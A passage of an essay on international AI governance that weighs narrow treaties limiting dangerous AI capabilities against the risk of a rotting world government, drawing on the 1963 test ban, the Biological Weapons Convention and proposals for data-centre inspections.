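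The copying among regulators that he described on the podcast needs no treaty. In *The World Forager Elite*, he adds that regulators take more blame for a failure if they departed from what others do. His main example is early 2020, when health authorities around the world abandoned their usual advice on epidemics within weeks and adopted lockdowns and masks. Almost none of them allowed small experiments with the alternatives, such as deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.

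A reader objected that rules on aircraft are alike because investigators study crashes and everyone adopts what works. This explains aviation well, because accidents are frequent enough for regulators to learn from and rarely kill more than a few hundred people. It would apply to AI outages too. Regulators have much less evidence about disasters that have never happened, so their agreement on those is more likely to reflect fashion. Rejecting a treaty would not preserve variety if every government copied the same untested rule anyway.

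A narrow agreement might avoid the worst risks of both centralised power and competing developers. Forethought has published a proposal to limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers could separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. Another proposal is for a convention that would take effect when AI crossed an agreed threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

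Narrow agreements have worked without a world government. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect the others' explosions with its own instruments, and any of them could withdraw with three months' notice. The treaty had no central authority that could decay. It did not bind France or China, which went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The world could tolerate these exceptions because each test added only a little fallout, but it could not tolerate even one exception to a ban on something that would kill everybody.

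A ban could be broken in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is also narrow, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Like work in a biological laboratory, automated AI research looks harder to detect than a nuclear test. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. So enforcing even a simple ban might require inspectors in every large data centre in the world, with the power to shut it down.

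Whether Hanson's objection applies therefore depends less on how many things a treaty forbids than on what enforcing it requires. One reader of *Will World Government Rot?* thought global institutions might escape rot if a central body dealt only with basic rights and threats to the whole planet, and left almost everything else to others. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization are getting weaker, which suggests global institutions do not always grow.

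An agreement on data centres could follow the same approach. Rival countries could inspect one another with their own experts and their own AI, instead of relying on a single agency that might decay or fall under one country's control. Members could also set the treaty to expire after ten years unless they voted to renew it. This would make an outdated ban easier to end, but a single government might also be able to block the renewal of a good one just as the danger was growing.
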